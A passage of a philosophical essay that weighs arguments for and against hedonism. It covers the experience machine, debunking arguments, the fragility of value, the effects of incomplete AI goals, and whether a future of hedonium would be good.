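Sinhababu has an argument that could fill this gap. He defines a good event as one that should please every possible being with moral feelings, where "should" means that the pleasure would be accurate, as seeing a triangle is accurate when a triangle is there. Different things please different beings, so he thinks that pleasure can be accurate for all of them only if it represents by resemblance, as a quotation represents someone's words. Pleasure resembles only pleasure in this way, so pleasure is what everyone should be pleased about. The step about resemblance is weak, because fear of a tiger is accurate if the tiger is dangerous, whether or not the tiger is afraid. If fear can be accurate about danger without resembling it, delight may be accurate about a friendship without resembling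 it.

Even if my pleasure is good, it takes a further argument to show that you have a reason to promote it. Rawlette gives three. One is that when she is in pain, it seems to her that anyone who could help ought to. Carlsmith's distinction applies here too, because this is a report of how pain seems. She also observes that the feeling of pain doesn't pick out any particular person who must act, but it doesn't follow that everyone has a reason to act.

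Her third argument is better. If a person is only a series of connected experiences, with no deeper self, then my pain next year is not mine in a way that gives me a special reason to prevent it. So if I have a reason to prevent it, I have the same sort of reason to prevent yours. But Carlsmith notes that a hedonist who accepts this view of persons could instead conclude that at each moment we have reason to care only about our pleasure at that moment. The argument shows that concern for my future and concern for other people may be either both justified or both unjustified, but it does not show which.

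None of this refutes hedonism, and Carlsmith says he isn't disputing its plausibility. He is not a hedonist, but he has defended hedonium against people who sneer at it, and he thinks the best possible pleasure would be sublime. He concludes that hedonists, like everyone else, have to compare their intuitions with other people's.

### What evolution can discredit

Another argument for hedonism starts from the origins of our moral beliefs. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought it equally rational to pursue one's own good (egoism) and to count everyone's good equally (universal benevolence). De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, tried to break the tie. They assumed that a belief loses its support if it comes from a process unconnected with the truth. Natural selection explains why we favour ourselves and our families,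 since our ancestors left more descendants by doing so. It doesn't explain a belief in helping strangers to our own disadvantage, which would normally have left them with fewer. They concluded that universal benevolence is more likely to be something we grasp by reason.

So far, this argument supports impartiality but not hedonism. To reach hedonism, Singer and de Lazari-Radek add Sidgwick's judgment that when we reflect on what is desirable in itself, we find only conscious experience, with pleasure good and pain bad. They also use the debunking argument against pluralists, who believe in several basic goods or duties. W. D. Ross, the best-known pluralist, regarded ordinary people's main moral convictions as knowledge. Singer and de Lazari-Radek think that evolution or culture can explain most of those convictions, and that we therefore have little reason to trust them.

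Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, replied that if this argument works, it discredits hedonism first. No moral belief has a more obvious evolutionary explanation than the belief that pain is bad, because an animal that enjoyed being injured would leave few descendants. The beliefs that evolution explains least well include the view that the best life is spent in ascetic contemplation or celibate communion with God. If we kept only the values that natural selection can't explain, we might keep views like these and reject the view that pleasure is good.

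De Lazari-Radek and Singer suggested that if every theory of well-being were open to debunking, none would have an advantage and we could go back to comparing them on other grounds. Kahane compares this to members of a cult who disagree about what makes their leader great, and then discover that they believe in his greatness only because someone brainwashed them. They should conclude that they have no reason to think him great, rather than go back to debating what makes him so.

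Sinhababu would answer that evolution gave us accurate introspection, because animals that didn't know what they were experiencing would have formed useless beliefs about their surroundings and died. Our belief that pleasure is good would then be a by-product of a reliable ability. Kahane replies, much as Carlsmith does, that knowing what pain is like is different from knowing that it is bad. Evolution could have given us an accurate sense of what pain is like while making us believe that it is bad for reasons unrelated to whether that belief is true.

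The argument for impartiality is also disputed. In *Rossian Pluralism, Egoism, and Pleasure*, Crisp (2016) held that egoism is no easier to debunk than universal benevolence, and that Ross's pluralism has not been ruled out. Natural selection would favour neither egoism nor universal benevolence exactly, since it favours care for relatives, especially close ones. In a 2025 article, Crisp treats egoism as the more vulnerable of the two once we also question common assumptions about personal identity. That helps de Lazari-Radek and Singer on impartiality, but it doesn't answer Kahane, whose objection applies to any claim about what is good for people.

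### The experience machine

The most famous objection to hedonism comes from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a machine that could give you any experience you liked, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. Once inside, you would think it was all really happening. Every two years you would come out briefly to choose your next set of experiences. You wouldn't need to stay out for other people's sake, since they could plug in too. Nozick thought we would refuse because we want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them. He also thought we want to be a certain kind of person, and that someone floating in a tank is not.

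Hedonists usually reply that we have good hedonistic reasons to distrust such a machine. Rawlette points out that its users could do nothing if it broke down or someone tampered with it. Nozick asks readers to assume that it works perfectly, but their instincts were formed in a world of unreliable machines and may not change with that assumption. Rawlette adds that if a machine could look after us better than we can look after ourselves, our intelligence and helpfulness would be unnecessary outside the tank too, and life there would be less attractive than we imagine.

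In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), Felipe De Brigard suspected that people refuse to enter an experience machine simply because they prefer the life they are used to. To test this, he asked students to imagine learning that they were already in one by mistake, and that they could either return to their real lives or stay and forget the conversation. Some students read that in real life they were in a maximum-security prison, and 87 per cent of them chose to stay in the machine. Others read that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco, and half of them stayed. In a third version, which gave no details of the real life, 46 per cent stayed.

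Dan Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!*, found that 84 per cent of people refused a machine like Nozick's. He then tried to remove the influence of people's preference for the life they already know. He asked about a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and who had had nearly all his best experiences in the machine. The stranger now had to choose one or the other for good, and participants said which was better for him, ignoring the effects on anyone else. This time 55 per cent chose the machine. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018), in *Nozick's Experience Machine*, found that tanks and electrodes also deterred people, with 29 per cent accepting the machine but 53 per cent accepting a pill with similar effects.

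These results seriously weaken the argument that people must value reality for its own sake because nearly everyone refuses the machine. Much of the refusal seems to come from attachment to one's present life and dislike of the equipment. But the results don't support hedonism either. If people cared only about pleasure, hardly any of De Brigard's students would have chosen to leave a machine designed to please them for a life they knew nothing about, but more than half did. In Weijers's version, 45 per cent still thought the less pleasant real life was better for the stranger. A pluralist would expect answers like these, since someone who values both pleasure and reality will give up reality to avoid prison but not for a small gain in comfort. Some of those who stayed may also have done so out of loyalty to the friends and projects they seemed to have inside the machine, which isn't a hedonistic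 motive.

Crisp has a version that avoids most of these difficulties, because it doesn't ask anyone to choose. In his example, two lives feel exactly the same from beginning to end. One person really has friends, understands the world and achieves things, while the other spends their whole life in a perfect simulation of the first person's life. Hedonism implies that the two lives are equally good for the people who live them. Most of us think the first is better, and fear of change or distrust of machines doesn't obviously explain why, since neither person switches lives and the simulation never fails. Crisp is a hedonist himself and accepts that the lives are equal. His example is the best evidence against hedonism, but it still rests on an intuition formed in a world where false friends usually let us down sooner or later.

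### Lives full of everything but pleasure

The experience machine offers a life with plenty of pleasure and little else. In *Lopsided Lives*, Pummer (2017) challenges pluralists with the reverse case, a life with no pleasure and a great deal of pain, but as much knowledge, friendship and freedom as you like. Pummer finds it plausible that there is some limit to how good such a life could be for the person living it. Hedonists can easily agree, because on their view it isn't good at all. Pluralists have to explain why enough knowledge and friendship couldn't make it wonderful.

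They might say that other goods stop helping once a life is painful enough. Suppose a life with no pleasure and 1,000 units of pain can never score above 50, while a life with slightly less pain has no upper limit. Take two otherwise identical lives, one with 1,000 units of pain and the other with 999.99, and give both the same enormous increase in knowledge and friendship. The second can now score a million, while the first still can't score above 50. A barely noticeable amount of pain therefore makes an enormous difference to how good a life can be, which is hard to believe. Pummer calls this hypersensitivity. Adding a minimum amount of pleasure to the rule only creates another threshold with the same problem. Calling the threshold vague doesn't obviously help, since some leading theories of vagueness still imply a sharp line somewhere.

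Another possibility is that nobody in constant agony could have much knowledge or friendship, which is true of human beings. Pummer replies that a theory of well-being should cover any possible being, and that there could be beings who feel terrible pain at every moment but can still concentrate on other things. This reply depends on a contested view of pain, on which all of a mind's pleasures could be replaced by pains without changing its thoughts or relationships.

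The best answer for pluralists is to limit how much the other goods can contribute to any one life, whatever its level of pain, with each addition counting for less as the limit gets closer. This avoids hypersensitivity, because no increase in knowledge can make the gap between two lives arbitrarily large. Pummer objects that the limit makes us oddly insensitive to large differences. In his example, going from 5 to 200 units of these goods raises their contribution from 300 to 999, but going from 500 to 20 million raises it by less than 0.01. I see little wrong with that for knowledge, since a person who already understands nearly everything gains little from one more fact. It is harder to accept for friendship or love. Pummer also thinks that a limit on each life brings hypersensitivity back in another form, because a lot can then depend on where one life ends and another begins.

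Hedonists face a similar problem with lives that are long and faintly pleasant. Crisp imagined a choice between the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who lived to 77, and the life of an oyster that feels only the mildest pleasure but can live as long as you like. If Haydn enjoyed 100 units of pleasure a day and the oyster enjoys 0.001, the oyster's life becomes the better one after 7.7 million years. Hedonists who can't accept this may say that no amount of mild pleasure adds up to enough intense pleasure, but Pummer notes that such views have hypersensitivity problems too. He also leaves open whether similar arguments would count against hedonism if we began with lives full of pleasure but without reason or satisfied desire. His puzzle shows that pluralism is harder to defend than it looks, but it doesn't show that hedonism is easier to defend.

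### One great good, or the only one

In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, which David Bourget and David Chalmers ran, about 53 per cent of the philosophers who answered the question on well-being accepted or leaned towards an objective list. On this pluralist view, several things make a life go better, whether or not the person wants or enjoys them. About 19 per cent favoured the satisfaction of desires, and little more than a tenth favoured hedonism or experientialism, the broader view that only experiences matter to well-being. Asked whether they would enter the experience machine, 77 per cent said no and 13 per cent said yes.

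The survey probably overstates support for the view that pleasure is the only thing good in itself. Someone can think pleasure is all that makes a life good for the person living it and still think justice, or a beautiful planet that nobody sees, is good in another way. But hedonists like Sinhababu think our moral intuitions are mostly wrong, so they have no reason to be troubled by survey results that may largely reflect those intuitions.

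Almost everyone on both sides accepts that pleasure is a great good and agony a great evil. That is enough to justify a large part of Pearce's programme. A pluralist can want to abolish depression and chronic pain, and to make people far happier, provided that they keep their friends and their contact with reality. Justifying a future devoted to pleasure alone requires the much stronger claim that nothing else is good, or at least that nothing else matters much in comparison, and none of the arguments above establishes that.

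However, pluralists still have a problem, because the weaker claim threatens goods other than pleasure more than it seems to. Suppose that a unit of energy can produce either 1,000 units of pleasure or one unit of friendship, and that a unit of friendship is worth 100 times as much as a unit of pleasure. Using the energy for pleasure still produces ten times as much value. If value simply adds up, the same is true of the energy from every star in the galaxy, so a pluralist who wants the highest total should make hedonium too. The limit that helps pluralists with Pummer's puzzle doesn't help here, because it applies to every good except pleasure. To keep friendship in such a future, they would have to say that pleasure also counts for less as it accumulates, or that a world with both is worth more than the sum of its parts.

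## Can any simple value serve as the target of a whole future?

A pluralist who adds up values can end up making hedonium, so how goods combine matters as much as which goods there are. It also determines how much we would lose if hedonists shaped the future and turned out to be wrong. Today, being wrong about what is valuable does little harm. A hedonist who wants to help people will cure their diseases and lift them out of poverty, and so will someone who thinks that knowledge or satisfied desires matter most, because health and money are useful for almost everything. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, point out that this agreement is contingent, and that a civilisation able to design its own minds would probably lose it.

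For us, the surest way to feel loved is to find someone who loves us. A civilisation that could produce the feeling without the other person would do so if it cared only about the feeling, because that would take fewer resources. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a companion essay, describes lives increasingly optimised for pleasure until they resemble undifferentiated bliss, with hardly any preferences left. Someone who values satisfied preferences would welcome the first steps, such as better health, but would eventually see each further step as a loss.

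### Yudkowsky's case against a single value

Eliezer Yudkowsky has written for decades about what a powerful AI should aim at. In *Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007), he recalls the futurist Greg Stock telling him that pills would one day simulate the joy of scientific discovery so well that real research couldn't compete. Yudkowsky agreed that this was possible, and said he would make sure never to take them. He argues that we can't reduce all value to happiness just by showing that it plays a part, or even the largest part, in most of our decisions. Happiness would have to be the only thing we care about in every decision.

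The pill is a small experience machine, so people may refuse it partly for the same reasons they refuse the tank. But Yudkowsky also thinks the value of one good can depend on the presence of another. He sees no value in a screensaver that makes beautiful pictures that nobody ever sees. He thinks a scientific discovery has its full value only if someone really discovers something and enjoys it.

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky extends this to the whole future and predicts that a future whose goals don't derive in detail from human values "will contain almost nothing of worth". He imagines a mind with nearly all our values but not our dislike of repetition, so it finds the best possible experience and replays it until the end of time. Another mind has all the feelings we most enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real, so it feels that it has helped a friend when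 it has no friends. A third makes real discoveries but isn't conscious, so nobody enjoys them. Yudkowsky isn't sure that this third mind is possible.

In *Complexity of value*, Yudkowsky also makes a more technical claim. He thinks that goals good enough to produce an acceptable future would take a large amount of data to specify if a programmer had to write them down completely, with no chance for the AI to learn more from people later. His main evidence is the philosopher William Frankena's list of things people seem to want for their own sake, including knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and adventure. None of them seems to be just a form of another. *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), the short version of Yudkowsky's paper *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*, therefore recommends that an AI's designers have it learn human values in detail instead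 of trusting a simple formula.

The claim that value is complex doesn't imply that it is fragile. Forgetting the parsley on a forty-item shopping list does little harm, while leaving the flour out of bread ruins it, even though bread needs only a few ingredients. Yudkowsky's examples are all like leaving out the flour, since each removes something that many other goods seem to depend on. He accepts that some omissions would do much less harm.

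Adding a goal to a good set of values also seems less dangerous than leaving a value out. *On the fragility of values*, a forum post, argues that an agent could maximise a fully specified set of good values plus something else and still produce a good world, provided the extra goal is small by comparison.

### A theorem about what an optimiser leaves out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied incomplete goals mathematically. They had in mind a designer who specifies only part of what she wants to an AI, but their result applies to any agent that pursues only part of what matters. They describe the world by L quantities, such as the amounts of knowledge and friendship in it, each with a lowest possible level. The true value of the world, U, is continuous and increases with each quantity. Resources are limited, so more of one thing eventually means less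 of another. The agent's goal depends on only some of the quantities, and the agent pursues that goal as far as it can.

Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every quantity missing from the agent's goal ends up at its lowest possible level. If any were higher, the agent could reduce it a little further and use the freed resources for something in its goal. They point out that this needn't be bad, because the omitted quantity may have been worth giving up.

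Their second theorem gives the condition under which an agent pursuing any incomplete goal will eventually bring true value to or below any level u, however low, provided that an omitted quantity can fall far enough. This is guaranteed if and only if, for every u, the set of possible states worth at least u is compact. Roughly, this means that changing the world enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worth less than u. One way to satisfy the condition is for the value of an extra unit of each quantity, per unit of resources, to keep falling towards zero as the quantity grows. Value and resource use must also each be a sum of separate contributions from each quantity, and an extra unit must always require at least some fixed positive amount of resources.

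The theorem applies only if an omitted quantity can fall far enough, which makes it less alarming for hedonists than it looks. An agent that cared only about knowledge could do unlimited harm by running painful experiments for ever, because suffering has no obvious limit in a large civilisation. But hedonists count suffering, and the friendship and knowledge they leave out can't fall below zero. So the theorem doesn't guarantee that their future would be terrible, though it might still be much worse than it could have been.

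The model also assumes that the quantities only compete and never help to produce each other. A reader of *On the fragility of values* objects that the modern world produces a lot of carbon dioxide without anyone trying to maximise it. Knowledge could be a by-product of hedonism in the same way, since turning a galaxy into hedonium would take a lot of physics. But this protects knowledge only while it is useful, and once the hedonium was running smoothly, a pure hedonist would keep only the scientists needed to maintain it.

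Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that a simple goal does much less damage if people can change it. Suppose that at each stage people direct the agent towards the quantities that currently matter most per unit of resources. If the agent wastes nothing and doesn't change the world too fast, each stage improves the world, and people can update the goal before it starts doing harm. If the agent can also hold everything else constant while it trades the least important quantity for the most important, the process converges on the best possible state, given some assumptions about the shapes of value and cost. So a civilisation could safely spend a century only on abolishing pain if it could then change its goal.

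### Three ways for goods to combine

Suppose a civilisation has one unit of resources. It spends x on pleasure and the rest, y = 1 − x, on another good such as knowledge. How much value it loses by spending everything on pleasure depends on how the two goods combine.

| Value of the future | Everything spent on pleasure | Best possible split | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| √x · √y | 0 | 0.5 | 100% |
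| √x + √y | 1 | 1.41 | 29% |
| x + y | 1 | 1 | none |

Suppose a future divides fixed resources between pleasure (x) and another good (y). If its value is √x · √y, each good is worthless without the other, so an even split is best and pure pleasure is worth nothing. If its value is √x + √y, each good has value by itself but each additional unit adds less. An even split is still best, but a future of pure pleasure has most of the possible value. If its value is x + y, the split makes no difference. The three formulas are equally short, so a simple formula can still produce a varied future.

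These results also depend on how efficiently resources produce each good. Suppose they produce pleasure ten times as efficiently as knowledge, so we replace x in each formula with 10x. If the goods simply add up, the best future is now pure pleasure. If their square roots are added, it is best to devote ten elevenths of resources to pleasure, for a value of √11, or 3.32. Devoting everything to pleasure gives √10, or 3.16, so the loss falls from 29 per cent to 5. But if the square roots are multiplied, the best split is still half and half, and pure pleasure still has no value. Pluralists should therefore worry about how efficient hedonium might be if they rely on diminishing returns alone, but not if they think that goods have value only in combination.

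Giving the neglected good a small share of resources can help a lot. If the two goods take equal resources to produce, devoting 1 per cent of the civilisation's resources to knowledge raises the multiplied version from zero to 20 per cent of its best possible value. Devoting 10 per cent raises it to 60 per cent.

Strict multiplication is hard to believe for individual lives. A happy baby knows almost nothing and has achieved nothing, but its happiness is surely worth something. Simple addition is hard to believe too, since it makes a universe of happy babies as good as any other universe with the same total. Many people's intuitions seem to lie between the two, so that a future of pure pleasure would be good but well short of the best available. The size of the shortfall is very unclear, and could be anything from 5 per cent of the best future's value to nearly all of it.

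### Other simple values

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, propose testing any moral theory by imagining an unstoppable "Golem Genie" that follows whatever principles you give it literally and enforces them throughout the universe forever. If you gave it hedonistic utilitarianism, they expect it would make hedonium, in the form of countless copies of one tiny mind.

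But hedonism is simple only once someone has explained what pleasure is, and the genie could choose between different definitions. Some neuroscientists think certain areas of the brain add a pleasant "gloss" to sensations that are neutral in themselves. A genie that used this definition and cared only about human pleasure might keep us all alive, lying on the ground in ecstasy. If it instead counted any reward signal as pleasure, it might build trillions of tiny programs that each push a number as high as it will go. These programs might feel nothing, in which case a hedonist would think the outcome worthless.

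Satisfying people's desires sounds more respectful of what they care about, but people have inconsistent desires, and one person's can conflict with another's. Muehlhauser and Helm suggest that the genie would find it easier to change our desires than to satisfy them, so it might make us want only to lie quietly on the ground. Telling it to satisfy only people's current desires would preserve those that rest on ignorance or cruelty. Muehlhauser and Helm prefer the desires people would have if they knew more and had the desires they wish they had. This goal takes only a sentence to state, but the genie would have to study billions of people to work out what the sentence meant. The goal therefore isn't a counterexample to Yudkowsky's thesis, which covers only goals that don't require the AI to consult us.

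An empty universe contains no suffering, so no outcome is better for someone who wants only to minimise suffering. Muehlhauser and Helm expect their genie, if given this goal, to kill everyone painlessly. Adding happiness as a tie-breaker, as lexical negative utilitarians do, doesn't help much in practice. If no amount of happiness can justify any suffering, even a tiny chance that one person will stub a toe is enough to favour the empty universe. People who give suffering great but not absolute weight can avoid this conclusion, but they have to specify that weight.

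Others put their hopes in intelligence or complexity. Centauri Dreams' *The Goodness of the Universe* (2021) proposes that the subtlety and value of our ethics and empathy grow with the complexity of the leading networks. This may be partly true of human societies, whose members have to cooperate to build anything complex. But a correlation between two things can break down when someone maximises one of them. By one standard mathematical measure, random strings of digits are the most complex, but a universe of random noise isn't worth making. A vast collection of elaborate torture chambers, no two alike, could still score highly on a measure that ignored noise. Intelligence has a similar flaw, because a mind could be brilliant at solving problems without being conscious or kind.

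In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2004) tries to repair hedonism by adding other values to it. He worries that maximising happiness in the universe, an aim he calls "Cosmic Hedonism", would lead to a "universal orgasm" in which mind, life and everything else we know disappear. He therefore adds growth, meaning an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns, which rules out a constant state of ecstasy. But he admits that adding growth wouldn't protect humans, who are far from maximally happy and could easily be replaced by something better. So he also adds choice, which allows people to stay unhappy or stagnate if they prefer.

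In *Joy, Growth and Choice* (2009), Goertzel defines joy as the feeling of increasing unity, and growth as the creation of new patterns from old ones. He thinks the universe could contain both without any individuals, and that only choice requires individuals. *Joy, Growth and Choice (revisited, hopefully clarified)* (2011) looks for a deeper connection, in which growth turns present possibilities into future realities, while choice selects which possible futures become real now.

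Goertzel's three goals of joy, growth and choice are better than one, but he combines them by taking a weighted average. If each unit of resources always adds the same amount to a given goal, the average is highest when everything goes to the goal with the most weighted value per unit, and the other two disappear. He could avoid this by making further gains in a goal count for less, or by multiplying the goals together, but he would then need to justify the formula. Choice also offers less protection than it seems to, because when two beings' choices conflict, Goertzel sides with the one whose choice will lead to more happiness and growth. An ordinary human who stood in the way of a blissful, fast-growing mind would usually lose. He acknowledges that the result is no longer a simple goal.

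### What hedonists can say in reply

Hedonists can reply that a true theory may be simple even if its consequences are strange. A few equations in physics explain an enormous variety of events. Frankena's list shows that people want many things, but they could do so even if only one of them were good. *Complexity of value* concedes that nobody can definitely establish its thesis without settling what makes anything good. Muehlhauser and Helm also suggest that our values might become simpler if we knew more and removed the contradictions among them, and they ask whether someone free to choose their own preferences would still want ice cream regularly.

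Our reluctance to launch a simple goal today does not show that the goal is wrong. We might refuse to give the genie hedonism only because we are uncertain and its decision is permanent. Similarly, nobody should stake the universe on a mathematical proof they have checked for one afternoon, though the proof may be correct.

Another reply is that our dislike of a uniform future is a bias. When we picture a galaxy of identical blissful minds, we may feel bored or slightly uneasy. But the minds wouldn't be bored, and each would find its experience as wonderful as if it were the only one. Pearce asks whether it is so outrageous to see the whole history of life as a stepping stone to "cosmic nirvana".

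Yudkowsky's account of boredom gives the hedonist some help. He thinks boredom is one of many possible ways to balance looking for something better against enjoying the best thing found so far. Evolution happened to give it to us, but in his view most possible minds would eventually stop looking and stick with the best option. A hedonist can therefore say that novelty is useful only until we know what is best. Yudkowsky accepts that boredom has this origin and still values novelty. A hedonist who dismissed this value as a product of evolution would invite Kahane's reply that evolution also produced our belief that pleasure is good.

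People may not know why they reject a uniform future. Muehlhauser and Helm describe an experiment in which researchers showed men photographs of two women and asked which was more attractive. The researchers sometimes swapped the photographs by sleight of hand and then asked the men to explain their choice. Most didn't notice the swap and readily gave reasons for preferring the woman they had rejected. Someone who says that hedonium would lack meaning may likewise be inventing a reason for a feeling that has another cause. That possibility should make us trust the feeling less, but it doesn't show that the feeling is wrong.

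### Would identical copies add anything?

The uniform future might be worth much less than hedonists expect, even by their own standards, if a second copy of an experience adds nothing to the first. *Quantity of experience* (Bostrom, 2006) distinguishes Duplication, the view that two brains in identical states have two experiences, from Unification, the view that they share one. Under Unification, a universe full of identical blissful minds would contain only one mind's worth of bliss.

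Bostrom defends Duplication. He argues that under Unification, torturing someone would add no pain to the world if an exact copy of that person's brain were already in the same state elsewhere. And if the universe is infinite, as he thinks it may well be, every possible human brain state would almost certainly occur somewhere whatever we did, so under Unification we could never add any pain or pleasure.

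His other argument is about evidence. Measurements show that the radiation left over from the Big Bang has a temperature of about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In an infinite universe, some observers will measure 3.1 by mistake. Our reading is good evidence only because far more observers get the right answer than the wrong one. If identical experiences counted only once, there would be just as many experiences of 3.1 as of 2.7, and we could learn nothing about the temperature from either reading.

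These are good reasons to think that there are two experiences, but someone can agree and still think that the second adds less value. In the forum post *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, Wei Dai imagines that all of humanity lives in a simulation with 100 identical copies. The people running it are short of money, and can either keep one copy for certain or take a 1 per cent chance of keeping all 100 and a 99 per cent chance of losing everything. On average, one copy survives either way, so someone who values every copy equally should be indifferent. Many people strongly prefer to keep one for certain. But they might well choose the same way with 100 different worlds, because they don't want to risk losing everything, so their preference doesn't show that they value extra copies less.

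It is also hard to say what counts as a copy. Bostrom imagines a computer that runs a conscious mind, then imagines splitting each of its wires lengthwise and insulating the halves from each other. The current flows as before, but the halves could now operate independently, so he concludes that there are two minds. He also argues that unreliable parts or partly separate circuits can make the number of identical experiences a fraction. A hedonist who accepted this could keep doubling the bliss in a galaxy of such computers by splitting their wires, with no extra energy, until the wires became too thin to work.

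Some people will take that as a reason to doubt that the number of copies matters. *The ethics of copying conscious states and the many worlds* describes the "Ignore-Copies" view, on which the number of physical copies isn't well defined and so can't matter. But according to the post, this view is in tension with the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible outcome happens in some branch of reality. If having more of the same experience makes no difference, it is hard to explain why we should care more about the more likely branches.

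A hedonist who isn't sure whether copies count could make every mind slightly different. One could dream of a blue circle and the next of a slightly bluer one, so they would have separate experiences even under Unification. This would take almost no extra resources and would satisfy the hedonist. It wouldn't satisfy Yudkowsky, because a trillion shades of blue are not the kind of variety he wants.

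### How narrow is the target?

Moorhouse and MacAskill ask how likely we are to reach a very good future if nobody makes a serious effort to find and promote the best one. They call a future "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of the best we could realistically achieve, with extinction counted as zero. They define value in terms of gambles, so a future isn't mostly great if you would give it up for a 50–50 chance of the best future or extinction.

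By this standard, even a wonderful future can fail. They describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live happily and freely, with no war and little suffering among animals or digital minds. It could still lose most of its possible value, perhaps because it is too small or because its people are mistaken about well-being. If pleasure is all that matters, those people waste resources on friendship and art that could have produced bliss. If a good life needs more than pleasure, a civilisation of "happiness machines" makes the opposite mistake. So caution alone gives us no reason to avoid hedonium, since a rich and varied future could be just as large a failure if the hedonists are right.

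To show how one flaw can spoil a future, Moorhouse and MacAskill model a future's value as the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future scores about 0.03, one at the 75th percentile scores 0.034, and the best in a thousand scores about 0.48. A future that scores 0.9 on four factors and 0.1 on the fifth gets only 0.07. These results depend on multiplying the factors; if we averaged them instead, the typical future would score 0.5 and the last example 0.74.

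They also have an argument that doesn't depend on multiplication. If value adds up without limit in proportion to resources, a near-best future would have to use most of the resources we can reach, and use them in nearly the best way. A perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of the possible value. They also expect the best uses of resources to be far better than almost all others, just as a few cities are far larger than the rest. Hedonists and pluralists who add up value this way would therefore each count only a narrow range of futures as near-best, but not the same range.

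Views that put an upper limit on value seem easier to satisfy, because a good enough future could get close to the limit without using every star. But if the limit applies to the whole universe, alien civilisations may already have brought total value so close to it that we can add very little. Over such a small range, the value we add is again roughly proportional to the resources we use. If the limit applies only to what our own civilisation adds, the result depends on how we count bad things. Suppose good and bad things have separate limits of the same size, and one star system of happy people is enough to get halfway to the upper limit. Then one star system's worth of suffering, spread across billions of galaxies, would cancel half of all possible good.

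The alternative is to subtract the bad from the good first and apply the limit to what remains. This makes the target easiest to reach, but Moorhouse and MacAskill think it has strange results. If a million galaxies of happiness exactly balanced a million galaxies of suffering, adding one happy star system would turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly great one.

Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that most plausible views set a narrow target. Their case is strongest for people who think that value keeps growing in proportion to resources. Others may reasonably doubt the definition, since few of us would give up the common-sense utopia for a 60 per cent chance of something better and a 40 per cent chance of extinction. They admit that preferring the gamble seems bizarre at first. We could still hit a narrow target, since people may aim for it. *Convergence and Compromise* reports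 that MacAskill now expects that, if we survive, the future will achieve 5 to 10 per cent of its potential on average, up from less than 1 per cent in an earlier book.

### Dividing resources between moral views

If we can't be sure which view is right, we could divide resources between several. Forethought thinks that partial agreement and trade is the most likely route to a mostly great future. Bostrom's suggestion in *Superintelligence* to turn everything except the Milky Way into hedonium is a trade of this kind, and it may make sense to someone who isn't certain that only total pleasure matters.

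Suppose you think hedonism is almost certainly true, but give a one-in-a-billion chance to a view on which a single galaxy of wonderful civilisations achieves 90 per cent of all possible value. Suppose also that a hundred billion galaxies are available and that the best possible future has a value of 1 on both views. Keeping the Milky Way for such civilisations then loses about 10⁻¹¹ in expected value from the chance that hedonism is true, and gains 0.9 × 10⁻⁹, or 90 times as much, from the chance that the other view is. On these assumptions, even a very confident hedonist should keep the galaxy.

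This result depends on counting the best future as 1 on both views. Suppose instead that a happy mind is worth the same on both, and that the Milky Way could hold either 10²⁴ people or 10⁴⁵ blissful minds. Then we should turn the galaxy into hedonium if there is even a one-in-10²⁰ chance that hedonism is true.

Neither way of comparing the views is obviously right. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the first has an absurd implication. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe we might affect is over a billion times larger than they had thought. Under the first method, someone unsure about ethics should have responded by giving views on which value is unlimited less than a billionth of their previous weight in ordinary decisions. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the better methods give those views more influence, at least when every option is better than extinction. But under the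 second method, the view with the largest numbers determines the decision almost every time, however unlikely that view is, so the result is hardly a compromise.

The choice of method also affects how much risk to take. In one of their examples, a safe option gives a 90 per cent chance of common-sense utopia and a 5 per cent chance each of the best future and extinction. A riskier option gives a 70 per cent chance of the best future, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of a terrible future. The risky option comes out far worse than extinction when they set the gap between extinction and the best future equal across views, but far better than the safe option when they compare the views in pairs, looking for judgements that both share.

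Dividing the universe between groups works best when they want different things. People who would be satisfied with one galaxy lose little by giving up the rest, and hedonists lose little by giving up one galaxy. Two groups that both want as many galaxies as possible have less to offer each other, though they can still avoid a destructive fight. Putting different goods in separate regions could be a serious mistake. If knowledge and joy are valuable only together, a universe that is half blissful ignorance and half joyless discovery would be worth nothing, so the pluralists' share has to contain lives with both. And someone who thinks nothing can justify serious suffering would accept a division only if every other group agreed not to cause any in its own territory.

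## Would intense pleasure and intense pain cost the same to produce?

Classical utilitarians also have reason to care whether other groups cause suffering within those groups' own territory, because pain subtracts from the total they want to raise. How much it subtracts depends partly on whether a joule of energy can produce more pain than pleasure. If it can produce much more, a small amount of energy used to cause suffering could cancel the pleasure produced with a far larger amount.

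### Shulman's calculation

Carl Shulman set out the sum in his 2012 post on Reflective Disequilibrium. Hedonium and dolorium would produce so much more feeling per joule than ordinary minds that he ignored everything else. For a hedonist, the value of colonising the galaxy is then roughly

net value ≈ (expected hedonium × H) − (expected dolorium × D)

where H is the pleasure that hedonium yields per joule and D is the pain that dolorium yields per joule. The expected amounts are weighted by probability, so a 10 per cent chance that someone spends 200 joules on dolorium counts as 20 joules.

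Suppose we expect 100 joules to go to hedonium and 20 to dolorium, and that H is 1. If D is also 1, the net value is 100 − 20 = +80. If D is 10, the same split of energy gives 100 − 200 = −100. The total is positive only if the ratio of hedonium to dolorium is greater than D/H, which is 10 in the second case. When H and D are equal, any surplus of hedonium is enough, and Shulman thought that quite weak benevolence could provide one. So could a few hedonists who chose to turn themselves into hedonium.

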